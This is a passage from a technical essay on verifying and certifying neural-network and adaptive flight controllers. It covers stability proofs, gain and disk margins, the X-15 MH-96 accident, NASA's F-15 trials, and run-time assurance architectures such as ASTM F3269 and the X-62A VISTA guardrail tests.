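The region in which Shi and colleagues' six-variable quadrotor is proved to be stable fills about 1 per cent of the box. That is less discouraging than it sounds, because a box with sides 46 per cent as long would also have only about 1 per cent of the volume. With lidar, the proven region fills about 0.1 per cent of a much smaller box, and the verifier had to examine 2.7 billion pieces.

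Harapanahalli and colleagues prove a property called contraction, which means that any two nearby paths of the controlled aircraft move closer together. If one path is the planned one, the aircraft converges to it. The network learns a measure of distance in which the gap shrinks by about 10 per cent a second. This measure can be up to about seven times the ordinary distance, so the theorem guarantees a smaller ordinary distance only after about 20 seconds.

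The proof also has gaps that matter for flight. It does not show that the aircraft stays inside the verified region, and some simulated paths left it before returning. It also puts no limit on the size of the commands, which are rates of change of thrust, roll, pitch and yaw. In the model, the quadrotor achieves these rates instantly, so the network is an outer loop and the proof does not cover the inner loop that turns the aircraft.

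This quadrotor is also less like an aeroplane than its number of variables suggests. In its equations, only thrust, roll and pitch affect acceleration, so the researchers split the ranges of roll and pitch into 100 boxes and left the other ranges whole. The forces on an aeroplane depend on its airspeed, angle of attack, sideslip, rotation rates and control surfaces, so a verifier has many more ranges to split.

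Other work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that stability proofs are generally difficult to extend to higher-dimensional systems. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) trained a working controller for a 12-variable quadrotor but reports difficulty verifying higher-dimensional systems. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) looks several steps ahead instead of requiring $V$ to fall at every step. For a six-variable quadrotor, looking further ahead enlarged the proven region by about 10 per cent but slowed verification. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (November 2026) still listed higher-dimensional systems as future work.

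Mistakes in the verification software are another danger. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier group's check of a six-variable aircraft had skipped part of the region. After they corrected the check, the earlier training method no longer produced a controller that could be verified.

There does not seem to be a comparable stability proof for a learned controller on a fixed-wing aircraft. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) comes fairly close. It uses a barrier function to keep a model aeroplane from stalling, flying too fast or descending below a minimum height. But the model describes only speed, climb angle, heading and position, so it covers guidance and not the inner loop. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) concerns barrier functions on a real jet, the VISTA F-16, but there they limit what the aircraft may do, which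 does not prove that a network can stabilise it.

Verification might take much less computation if it covered only the states the vehicle could reach in the next few moments. Henzinger and colleagues proposed checking the certificate over those states during operation, and tried this on a simulated satellite rendezvous. The check has to finish before the next observation is due, and the vehicle needs a safe response if the check fails.

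### Ordinary margins for a network

Defenders of learned control have a simpler reply, which is to analyse a network in the way that engineers analyse a gain schedule. A trim point is a steady flight condition in which all the forces and moments balance. Near a trim point $x_0$, a smooth network $N$ is almost a straight line:

$$N(x)\approx N(x_0)+K(x-x_0).$$

The matrix $K$ contains the slopes of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. These slopes are gains, like those in a gain table. Software can calculate them from the network's formula, and an engineer can then find ordinary gain and phase margins.

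Izzo and colleagues used this method to find how much delay their quadcopter networks could tolerate. Because the networks were approximations, the quadcopter did not hover exactly at the intended point, and the researchers had to find the true hover point before calculating the slopes. They also chose smooth activation functions. A ReLU network has kinks where the slope is undefined, and if a trim point fell on a kink, an engineer would have to analyse both sides of it.

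This analysis has to cover only the trim points, which can depend on far fewer variables than the aircraft's full state. An aircraft may have nine or more state variables, but its trim points might depend on only speed, height and bank angle. A grid with 100 values of each has a million trim points, which a computer could analyse quickly for a small network. That is a far denser check than the 30 or so schedules of a typical conventional controller. The grid still leaves gaps between points, but a proven limit on how fast the slopes change would cover them.

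Gain and phase margins don't measure how a controller handles large disturbances. Near zero, the one-node controller $u=-3\tanh x$ for the system $x'=x+u$ is almost the same as $u=-3x$, and the two have identical margins. Because the system is unstable without control, the loop becomes unstable if its gain is too low, but the gain could fall by two-thirds, or 9.5 decibels, before that happened. The phase margin is about 70 degrees, and both figures are comfortably above the usual minimums.

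But the command can never exceed 3 in magnitude. If a gust pushes the state to 4, the rate of change is about $4-3=+1$, and the state never returns. The region of attraction ends at about 2.98, whereas $u=-3x$ stabilizes the system from any starting point, even though the two controllers have the same margins.

Conventional gain-scheduled controllers also lack a strict proof of stability between design points, and engineers check large manoeuvres in simulation and then in flight. It would be inconsistent to reject a network merely because it lacks a proof that nobody demands of a gain schedule.

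The comparison is still not quite equal. The law with the flaw at 0.5 has a slope of exactly $-2$ at zero, so its margins there are perfect. A gain schedule is unlikely to contain such a flaw because it interpolates between known entries. Izzo and colleagues use a polynomial to predict how small changes in the starting state affect the whole manoeuvre. This gives them guarantees near a planned path, but it would not reveal a flaw away from that path.

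### Bounding the network's nonlinearity

Robust control, the branch of control theory that deals with uncertain systems, offers a proof that avoids splitting the state space into boxes. It replaces each node of the network with a simple limit on what that node can do. The output $w$ of a ReLU or tanh node always lies between zero and its input $v$, which engineers can write as

$$w\,(v-w)\ge0.$$

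They then look for a Lyapunov function that falls for every output allowed by this inequality.

For example, let $u=-2x-w$, where $w$ is the output of a node whose input is $x$. Then $w=sx$ for some $s$ between 0 and 1, although $s$ may vary with $x$. The system becomes $x'=-(1+s)x$, and with $V=x^2/2$,

$$V'=-(1+s)x^2\le-x^2.$$

This proves stability from every starting point, for ReLU, tanh and any other function within the limits. For larger systems, a computer searches for $V$ by semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation in which the amount of computation grows much more slowly with the number of variables than it does when splitting boxes.

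The FAA's rules already include gain and phase margins, as Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, point out. They train networks to meet a stricter requirement called a disk margin, which allows for changes in gain and phase at the same time. In its symmetric form, a disk of size $\alpha$ guarantees stability for any gain between

$$\frac{2-\alpha}{2+\alpha}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{2+\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

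times the expected value. With $\alpha=2/3$, the gain could be anywhere from half to double what the designers expected, which includes the usual 6 decibels.

Junnarkar and colleagues train the controller by alternating between two steps. Reinforcement learning first improves the controller's performance. If the program cannot then prove that the controller has the required margin, it replaces it with a similar one that does. Izzo and colleagues left open how to train a network to a required margin, and this method partly answers that question. But Junnarkar and colleagues demonstrated it only on a simulated flexible rod on a cart, and their version assumes that the equations of the controlled system are linear. They say that the method extends to nonlinearities that engineers can bound in a similar way.

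A proof that limits each node of a network separately may be too pessimistic to show that a stable controller is stable. For example, if two identical nodes have outputs that cancel exactly, the proof still has to allow for one being fully on while the other is off. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) describes the network's inputs and outputs more tightly, with polynomial inequalities, and can restrict the analysis to a chosen region.

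### The model and the aircraft

Every proof described here is about equations rather than a real aircraft. Shi and colleagues state that they assume known dynamics. One of the stability problems in the 2026 verification contest is even further removed from the aircraft because, according to Ladner and colleagues, it replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small network trained to approximate them. A proof about that network applies to the original equations only if it accounts for the approximation error.

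A proof can allow for some model error if engineers state how large it may be. Suppose the controls in the one-variable system are only $b$ times as effective as expected, so that $x'=x+bu$. With $u=-2x+e(x)$ and an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the same calculation shows that the state ends within

$$\frac{b\,\varepsilon}{2b-1}$$

of zero, provided that $b$ is more than one half. At full effectiveness this is $\varepsilon$. At 75 per cent it is $1.5\varepsilon$, and at 55 per cent it is $5.5\varepsilon$. At 50 per cent or less the proof fails. The hand-written law $u=-2x$, which has no error at all, also stops working at 50 per cent. Model error therefore threatens both controllers, but it leaves less room for the network's own mistakes.

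Real aircraft differ from simple models in several ways, and some are easier to include in a proof than others.

**Actuator limits.** Yang et al. and Shi et al. both cap the size of the commands in their proofs. In Shi et al.'s pendulum example, cutting the maximum torque to an eighth reduced the proven region by about 9 per cent. Limits on how fast a control surface can move are harder to include, because the surface's position becomes another state variable.

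Phase margins account for small delays near a trim point, but a proof over a whole region needs a model that includes recent commands as state variables. If a controller sends 50 commands a second to each of three surfaces, with a delay of 40 milliseconds, the model needs six more variables, two past commands for each surface.

**Flexible structure.** Each way a wing can bend adds two variables, one for displacement and one for speed. An aeroplane with nine variables for its velocity, attitude and rotation, three for its moving surfaces and four for two bending motions has 16 in total, compared with ten in the largest verified quadrotor. A disk margin can cover some of this flexibility without extra variables, but its simplest form applies only to a linear model.

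Engineers can account for wind in a stability proof by including a range of gusts, and for icing by including a range of changes in lift and control effectiveness. The ranges in existing proofs can be very small. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) analyses a six-variable quadrotor with a wind disturbance of at most 0.003, which is about 1/3,000 of gravity if the units are metres per second squared. With the drag figure that Izzo and colleagues used for their own quadcopter, that corresponds to a wind of six millimetres per second. Ice can also change the angle at which a wing stalls, so the model needs the right equations as well as a wide enough range of parameter values.

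If an aircraft loses part of a wing, its equations of motion may fall outside the range engineers considered. A stability proof for the intact aircraft then no longer applies, and a gain schedule designed for the intact aircraft has the same limitation. This is a major reason for interest in controllers that adapt in flight.

Rushby's list of differences between models and real aircraft applies to any control law, but a network can make these problems worse. Designers of conventional controllers choose gains with margins in mind, whereas ordinary training rewards whatever works in the simulator, including behaviour that depends on the simulator's errors. Engineers also usually know how a gain schedule will respond if model error carries the aircraft outside the verified region, but they may have no idea what a network will do there.

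Training with required margins reduces the first problem, and proving stability for a range of models reduces both. If such a proof succeeded for a full aircraft, the remaining question would be whether the real aircraft stays within the assumed range. Flight-test engineers already check this for conventional control laws by measuring how the aircraft responds to its controls and comparing the results with the model.

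## Controllers that keep learning in flight

The objection to learned control is strongest for adaptive controllers, because the controller flying the aircraft is no longer quite the one engineers examined before take-off. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, point out that certified software has to behave in service as it did in testing. They think the main difficulty is proving that the learning settles on the same answer each time, does so within seconds, and does not make the aircraft unstable in the process.

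### How model-reference adaptive control works

In model-reference adaptive control, engineers write a reference model, a formula for how the aircraft should respond to a command. In flight, the computer subtracts the model's response to each command from the aircraft's actual response to get the tracking error. An adaptive law then changes the controller's parameters in the direction that should shrink the error.

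Take the one-variable system again, but suppose that engineers don't know how unstable it is. The system, the reference model and the controller are

$$x'=ax+u,\qquad x_m'=-x_m+r,\qquad u=-kx+r,$$

where $a$ is the unknown number and $r$ is the command. If $k$ equals $a+1$, the system behaves exactly like the reference model. Since nobody knows $a$, the controller adjusts $k$ as it goes:

$$e=x-x_m,\qquad k'=\gamma\,e\,x.$$

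The constant $\gamma$ sets the speed of learning. When $x$ is positive and larger than the reference model's value, $k$ rises and the controller pushes $x$ down harder.

A Lyapunov function proves that this works. Let $k^*=a+1$ be the right gain. The error then obeys $e'=-e-(k-k^*)x$, and

$$V=\frac{e^2}{2}+\frac{(k-k^*)^2}{2\gamma}\quad\text{gives}\quad V'=-e^2,$$

because the terms containing $k-k^*$ cancel. So $V$ never rises, and for any bounded command the tracking error goes to zero whatever $a$ is. The proof does not show that $k$ reaches $k^*$. If $x$ and the command stay at zero, $k$ does not move at all.

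A neural network lets the controller compensate for an unknown curve instead of one unknown number. The command becomes

$$u=-2x+r-\sum_j w_j\,\varphi_j(x),$$

where the $\varphi_j$ are the outputs of the network's nodes, and each weight follows the same kind of law, $w_j'=\gamma\,e\,\varphi_j(x)$. If some set of weights would cancel the unknown forces exactly, the proof carries over. Usually the best weights leave a small mismatch $\varepsilon(x)$. Then $V'=-e^2+e\,\varepsilon(x)$, which can be positive when $e$ is small, and the weights can drift.

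### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aeroplane that a B-52 bomber carried to 45,000 feet and released. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes Honeywell's MH-96, the adaptive system on one of the three X-15s built. The MH-96 adjusted one damping gain for each axis of rotation. It had a reference model for pitch and roll, but no neural network and no proof of stability.

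The MH-96, an adaptive controller flown on one of the X-15s, raised each gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly at the edge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. A conventional designer would set the gain at half the value that causes instability, but the MH-96 was designed to leave almost no margin. This gave the pilot nearly the same response over most of the flight without a gain schedule or airspeed measurements. Pilots rated the aircraft about the same as the two X-15s with fixed-gain systems, except in thin air, where they rated it better.

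The MH-96 could set its gain too low in response to electrical noise or sharp stick movements. During re-entry, slack in the mechanical linkage hid the oscillation, so the gain stayed too high as the air thickened. The actuators could move the tail surfaces no faster than 26 degrees a second. The surfaces lagged behind faster commands, which could make the loop unstable. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because pitch commands were using all the movement of the tail surfaces, which also controlled roll.

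On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took this aircraft to 266,000 feet. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the flight from its records. One minute after release, the motor of an experimental probe in a wing-tip pod began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Managers had not required environmental testing of such equipment. Adams reported computer and instrument malfunction lights, and later the loss of the pitch and roll dampers. Meanwhile, the nose was drifting to the right.

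Adams had switched the main attitude instrument to a mode pilots seldom used, and his later control movements suggest he was reading it as if it were in its normal mode. He apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he took direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air. Ground controllers had signs of trouble from the first minute, but they told Adams he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported a spin.

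The X-15 came out of the spin upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft started to break up. According to NASA's 1971 account, the system failed to lower its own gain because large signals saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation that the gain changer was supposed to detect. As a result, the gain went above the critical value.

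Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing started the accident and that loads from the MH-96's oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it, and that the oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the MH-96. The original investigators paid more attention to the pilot. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, they recommended a heading indicator in the control room and medical screening for vertigo.

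Rushby gives the accident one line in a list of certification difficulties, describing it as a crash and death "due to adaptive control". That fairly describes the last 17 seconds, but it leaves out the untested probe, the confusing instrument and the reassurance from the ground. It also suggests that the oscillation was peculiar to adaptive control. Tremant (1962), in *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System*, reports a residual oscillation, mainly in roll, on early X-15 flights with the ordinary stability system. But pilots of the other two aircraft selected the gains themselves, whereas the MH-96 could raise its own gain past the safe limit after Adams had recovered from the spin.

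*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the accident the only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. This one accident is little evidence of how often such systems fail. The X-15s made 199 flights, 65 of them with the adaptive MH-96 system, so a single fatal accident unrelated to the control system would have had about a one-in-three chance of happening on an MH-96 flight.

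### A proof whose assumptions failed

By about 1980, control theorists had the stability proofs that the MH-96 lacked, provided that engineers had the form of the aircraft's equations right. In 1985 Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein showed how much depended on that condition. Their example was a generic system, not an aircraft:

$$y'=-y+2v,\qquad v''+30v'+229v=229u.$$

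The second equation describes a fast, well-damped part that smooths the command $u$, much as an actuator does, and settles within half a second. Leaving it out and treating $v$ and $u$ as equal can still lead to a wrong conclusion about stability. With feedback $u=-ky$, the simplified system is stable for every positive $k$, but the full system becomes unstable once $k$ exceeds about 17.

The gain that matched their reference model was 1, so a fixed controller would have had a seventeenfold margin. The adaptive law could use up that margin by itself. This is easiest to see when the command is zero. The reference model then stays at zero, the tracking error is $y$ itself, and the law becomes

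$$k'=\gamma y^2.$$

$k$ can only rise, because $y^2$ is never negative. This does no harm in the stability proof, where $y$ decays to zero and $k$ stops rising. But a real system always has some vibration or sensor noise. If the measured $y$ keeps oscillating with an amplitude of 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 1, $k$ rises by an average of 0.125 per second and goes from 1 to 17 in about two minutes. The loop then becomes unstable, and the growing oscillation raises $k$ even faster.

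Rohrs and colleagues produced such instability in simulation with a small periodic disturbance, and also with a periodic command at about 2.6 cycles a second, the frequency at which the full system's response lags by half a cycle. The theorem was correct, but its guarantee did not hold because it assumed a system without the fast part. Every aircraft has such a part, because it has actuators and a structure that bends. The controllers used no neural network or curve fitting.

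Neural networks can drift in the same way. *Simulation and Flight Test Assessment of Safety Benefits and Certification Aspects* (Steck, Rokhsaz and colleagues, 2003) cites work on robot arms in which ordinary training during operation made the network's weights grow without limit if there were unknown disturbances or the network could not reproduce the function it needed. Modified training rules corrected this.

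### The repairs and their cost

Engineers now have several ways to stop the drift, and each gives up part of what the original proof promised.

One remedy is a dead zone, in which learning stops whenever the tracking error is below a threshold. Noise then no longer moves the gain, but the controller also tolerates real errors below the threshold, and engineers have to know how large the noise can get. Another remedy is to clamp the gain. In the 1985 example, an upper limit of 8 would keep $k$ less than halfway to the point of instability. Clamping does not restore the whole proof, and it prevents the controller from handling damage that requires a gain above 8.

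A third repair, called leakage, continually pulls the gain back:

$$k'=\gamma\,(e\,x-\sigma k).$$

With a zero command, the system $x'=x+u$ settles where $k=1$ and $x^2=\sigma$. If $\sigma=0.05$, the state therefore settles 0.22 away from the target, even without noise. Having the leak pull the gain towards 2, the right value for the undamaged system, removes this offset. After damage, though, the leak keeps pulling the gain towards 2, which is no longer the right value.

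Hovakimyan, of the University of Illinois, promotes a design called L1 adaptive control, which separates the speed of learning from robustness. The controller estimates changes quickly, but a filter removes the fastest part of its corrections before they reach the control surfaces. This keeps the corrections from exciting fast dynamics that the model leaves out, but it also means the controller can't counteract disturbances too fast for the filter to pass.

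Some later guarantees hold only under stated conditions. *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, by Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, proves that the aircraft's motion stays bounded if the commands change slowly enough. Actuator limits cause a different problem. When a control surface is already at its limit, the error persists and a simple adaptive law keeps changing its parameters, though no change can help. The method in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, calculates how much of the error comes from the limit and adapts only to the rest.

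Dydek and colleagues tested this design on a simulated X-15 that lost 80 per cent of the effectiveness of one tail surface. The aircraft went out of control with a reconstructed MH-96 but completed its flight with the new controller. Their conclusion that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller is too strong. The fault they simulated was not the one Adams faced, and their simulation did not reproduce his recovery from the spin or include the dynamics of the rotation sensors. They also describe a limit on how far the control surfaces could move but none on how fast, although the speed limit was central to the real oscillation. Their result is good evidence that the new design can survive one large, sudden failure.

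### Neural networks on NASA's F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System put neural networks on a modified F-15 fighter. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) describes an early design with two kinds of network. Engineers trained one before flight on wind-tunnel data and then froze it. It supplied the aircraft's stability coefficients, which measure how strongly the forces on the aircraft respond to its motion and control surfaces. The other kept learning in flight. It compared the frozen network's coefficients with estimates from flight data and sent corrections to the controller, for instance after a rudder stuck.

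To check the frozen network, engineers should confirm that its weights load onto the aircraft unchanged, compare its outputs with known valid ranges, and look for unexpected jumps in its outputs between the wind-tunnel data points. Mackall and colleagues offer no comprehensive procedure for checking the network that kept learning, and say that NASA was still researching one.

In a later version, a network added its own corrections directly to the control commands. NASA pilots tested it in formation flight while the software held one of the two horizontal tail surfaces still to imitate a failure. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported the results in 2007. With the network learning, the aircraft generally responded better in pitch, but it tended to develop roll oscillations that the pilots' own corrections sustained. An adaptive law that only reduces tracking error does not account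 for how the pilot will react to the changed aircraft. The flights showed that a network could learn usefully on a real fighter, with safety monitors ready to disengage it, but they fell well short of showing that it made a damaged aircraft safer overall.

Good control can make learning harder. Suppose one degree of aileron produces a roll rate of 2 degrees a second, and the controller estimates this figure by dividing changes in roll rate by changes in aileron. In calm flight it might move the ailerons by only 0.01 degrees, which should change the roll rate by 0.02 degrees a second. Sensor noise of 0.1 degrees a second would then put the estimate off by 10, five times the true value. Jacklin and colleagues describe this problem and two remedies, pausing the learning or deliberately shaking the controls. They say both are very difficult to verify.

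### Certification and present use

In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) report an FAA-sponsored study by NASA and Honeywell. They write that safety assurance assumes engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. Honeywell's team went through DO-178C objective by objective for one example of an adaptive controller. They found that the standard's applicability is extremely difficult to determine for adaptive systems in general, but possible for a particular one.

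The study also recommends addressing adaptation from the system level down, instead of leaving it to the software team. A system requirement might limit how far and how fast each gain can move from its tested value. Engineers can use ordinary methods to verify the software that enforces this limit, and then analyse the aircraft for every gain the limit allows.

The FAA has planned for adaptive controllers separately from frozen models. In its roadmap, it warns that an adaptive system may learn from anomalous information and lose some of its initial safety. Such systems may need new regulations, for example to require active monitoring or repeated certification. A designer could avoid part of the risk by restoring the tested parameters before every flight, so that errors do not carry over to the next.

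Wilkinson and colleagues found adaptive systems in missile guidance but none in civil aviation. Boeing has also put model-reference adaptive control into production on a laser-guided version of JDAM, a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. Adding a laser seeker to the nose changes the bomb's aerodynamics, and the adaptive controller compensates for this without a complete redesign of the autopilot. This shows that adaptive inner loops can work outside the laboratory. But a bomb flies once, for a minute or so, with nobody aboard, so its record is weak evidence that adaptive control is reliable enough for an airliner.

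Recent civil research has been tested only in simulation. *Adaptive Autopilot Design and Implementation for Cessna Citation X* (Andrianantara, Ghazi and colleagues, 2026) describes an autopilot that combines four neural networks that learn in flight with a running estimate of how the business jet responds to its controls. A single configuration covers the cruise envelope without gain scheduling. In simulated turbulence and gusts, the autopilot followed height, climb and heading commands accurately, and the paper reports that it outperformed the jet's existing autopilot. The controller divides by its estimate of control effectiveness, so an estimate near zero would produce an enormous command. The designers added logic to keep the estimate away from zero.

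The aircraft model used by Andrianantara and colleagues includes limits on how far and how fast the control surfaces can move. But the model comes from the same flight simulator they used for comparison, so the tests could not reveal dynamics the simulator lacks. They still call certification a significant hurdle. They consider an adaptive autopilot for height and heading a safer way into service than adaptive control of the surfaces, although their design also adapts the inner loops.

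### What freezing the model changes

None of the six premises of the objection disappears entirely when a developer freezes the model, but several become weaker.

| Premise | Adaptive controller | Frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone must show safety before flight | Applies | Applies equally |
| 2. Behaviour comes from data, not a specification | Applies, and the data include the current flight | Applies, but training has ended |
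| 3. A good fit does not limit the worst error | A bound has to cover every parameter value the controller might reach | A bound has to cover one function |
| 4. Testing cannot show very low failure rates | Hours flown with one set of parameters may say little about the next | All hours count towards the same function |
| 5. Ordinary software assurance does not transfer | Weights have no traceable purpose, and they change after testing | Weights have no traceable purpose |
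| 6. Nobody has a full-scale proof | A proof must cover the aircraft's state and the parameters | A proof must cover only the aircraft's state, if the network has no memory |

Freezing the controller before flight removes the additional problem that the evidence describes a different controller from the one in use. It also prevents drift and failed learning, but the controller can no longer compensate for damage that nobody planned for.

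The line between controllers that learn in flight and those that don't is less sharp than the FAA's terms suggest. An adaptive law is a fixed program that updates a number, $k$, in its memory. Many ordinary autopilots also store a running total of past errors and use it to remove a steady offset, but engineers don't generally regard this as learning. A frozen recurrent network has a memory too, so it can respond differently after damage even though its weights never change. Engineers would have to include that memory in any stability proof, just as they include $k$.

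How much a controller's behavior can change in flight may matter more than whether its developer calls the model frozen. If a controller has one adaptive gain that must stay between 1.5 and 4 and can change only slowly, engineers can calculate its stability margins for the whole range. Such a controller could be considerably easier to certify than a large frozen network with a long memory.

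## Trusted monitors and fallback controllers

Another reply to the objection is that the learned controller can fly the aircraft without a guarantee of its own if trusted software monitors the flight and hands control to a conventional controller before the aircraft exceeds a limit. This arrangement is called run-time assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s.

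For example, a fast but unproven program can sort a list, and a simple program can check that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, a slow but proven program sorts the original list. The final list is therefore correct even when the fast program fails.

Flight is harder because it can't be restarted after an error, so the monitor has to act while the aircraft can still recover. Sha's aviation example was the Boeing 777, which has complex flight control software for normal use and a simpler backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

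### The parts of the system

The American standards body ASTM published a standard for this arrangement, F3269, in 2017. It applied to unmanned aircraft. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), no longer has "unmanned" in its title and offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assurance at design time. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the draft of that edition, which some of them helped to write. The system has five parts:

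- an untrusted controller, which the standard calls the complex function
- an input manager, which checks sensor data before the trusted parts use them
- a safety monitor, which looks for dangerous behaviour
- a switch, which decides whose commands reach the aircraft
- one or more recovery functions, the trusted fallbacks

The monitor can track the aircraft's state, such as its height, or the untrusted controller's commands. The developer must show that wherever the untrusted controller operates, a monitor can detect misbehaviour in time and a fallback can bring the aircraft to safety. Where either is missing, the developer must add it or forbid operation there. The switch itself must also be safe.

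A fallback does not always have to save the aircraft. In a German Aerospace Center study of cargo drones, the fallback ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, so that it never flies over a town.

### How much height a recovery needs

Suppose that an aircraft must stay above a floor, and a learned controller has it descending at 50 m/s. The fallback can pull up with a net upward acceleration of 20 m/s². It stops the descent in 2.5 seconds, and in that time the aircraft loses

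$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{50^2}{2\times20}=62.5\text{ m}.$$

If half a second passes before the pull-up takes effect, the aircraft descends another 25 m, so the monitor must act at least 87.5 m above the floor.

This assumes that the descent does not steepen during the delay. But the learned controller may still be in command for part of that half-second, and it may be pushing the nose down. If $d$ is the greatest downward acceleration it can cause and $\tau$ is the delay, the height needed is

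$$H=v\tau+\tfrac12 d\tau^2+\frac{(v+d\tau)^2}{2a}.$$

With $d=10$ m/s², $H$ rises to about 102 m. If ice also cuts the available upward acceleration to 15 m/s², $H$ is about 127 m. At a descent of 5 m/s, $H$ is only 7 m even in the icy case. A trigger fixed at 127 m would needlessly prevent gentle flight close to the floor, so the monitor should recalculate $H$ from the current speed.

Run-time assurance appeals mainly because the formula holds for any controller, including a deliberately hostile one. It does not depend on the network's weights, training data or average error. Engineers need only the delay, the accelerations and the accuracy of the sensors, all of which they can measure in flight tests.

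The formula assumes that the aircraft is upright. If it is upside down and takes two seconds to roll level, it loses at least another 100 m before the pull-up can begin. The boundary of safe handover therefore depends on attitude and rotation as well as on height and speed. Finding that boundary is similar to the problems that stability proofs have to solve, but easier, because the controller to be analysed is the fallback, which engineers can keep simple. Rushby suggests monitoring a Lyapunov function as a guardrail and having a crude classical controller take over at its edge. He adds that this controller could have far fewer gain schedules than usual, since it only has to keep the aircraft safe and need not perform well.

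This kind of guard does not ensure that the learned controller does its job. The aircraft could stay within its limits and never reach its target, as with the flawed control law inside its barrier. Engineers could add a time limit, but they would have to anticipate the problem.

### Handing over control

A badly designed switch between controllers can cause problems of its own. Suppose the fallback takes over at 87.5 m, climbs a metre and returns control, and the learned controller dives again. The aircraft then bounces along the boundary as the controllers alternate. Engineers call this chattering and can prevent it by requiring a much larger margin before returning control. Switching at the wrong moments can also make the aircraft unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own.

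One way to soften the handover is to blend the two sets of commands. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues describe a system that repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. It finds the smallest safety margin $h$ along the simulated path and sends the aircraft the command

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta h},$$

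where $\beta$ is a positive constant. Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is almost zero and the pilot's command passes through. When the margin reaches zero, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup has full control.

Singletary and colleagues tested this on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16, in September 2024. In 14 test points over five flights, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on height, load and position. The jet stayed within its height limits and out of the forbidden airspace, but it exceeded the 4 g load limit by fractions of a g. In the equations behind the guarantee, the load approaches its commanded value without overshooting, but the real jet's response is more complicated. A small extra margin would have kept the load within the limit. The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a height limit, because the system left the pilot with partial control.

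The pilot in those tests stood in for an untrusted controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, a 2024 paper, replaced the pilot with a network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation, on a model of the same jet.

### How reliable the guard has to be

Run-time assurance moves the burden of proof from the network to the guard (the monitor, switch and fallback together). How reliable the guard must be depends on how often the learned controller needs rescuing. If it needs rescuing once in 100 flight hours and the guard fails in one rescue out of 10,000, the aircraft is lost about once in a million hours, which is a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. To meet the limit at that rescue rate, the guard could fail no more than once in ten million rescues.

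With a better learned controller, the guard doesn't have to be as reliable. If rescues are needed only once in 10,000 hours, the guard can fail in one of every 100,000 rescues and the combined failure rate will still be one in a billion hours. Nobody has to measure that combined rate directly. Testing can help establish how often rescues are needed, because 30,000 hours without one would support the figure of one in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence.

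Engineers can multiply the two rates only if the guard is no more likely to fail when it is needed than at other times. Severe icing might simultaneously cause the network to make errors, weaken the pull-up and block an airspeed sensor that the monitor relies on. The guard also needs protection from the network, for example by running on a separate computer, so that a software fault in one cannot corrupt the other.

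Regulators would require the trusted parts, such as the monitor and fallback controller, to be developed rigorously. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, every trusted part has to meet level A if the learned controller's function would normally require level A. AI Standards Hub's *ASTM F 3269* summarises the published rule more generally, as requiring these parts to meet the level set by the safety assessment.

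The standard does not require assurance of the complex function. The industry's general guidelines for developing aircraft systems, ARP4754, are stricter. Where two independent items must both go wrong to cause a catastrophe, a developer can build one to level A and the other to a lower level, but no lower than C. Level C is also the highest level covered by the first machine-learning standard that SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting. A learned controller with a level A guard might therefore fall within that limit, if the regulator agreed that the two were independent. The draft would still not cover a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

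### Learned controllers on fighters

Learned controllers have flown full-size jets under this kind of protection since 2022. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports that the X-62A flew 12 times between 1 and 16 December that year. Agents from AFRL's own programme fought a simulated opponent at long range, and agents from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, practised dogfights against simulated AI opponents. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one learned model flown in ACE was a liquid time-constant network, a kind of recurrent network.

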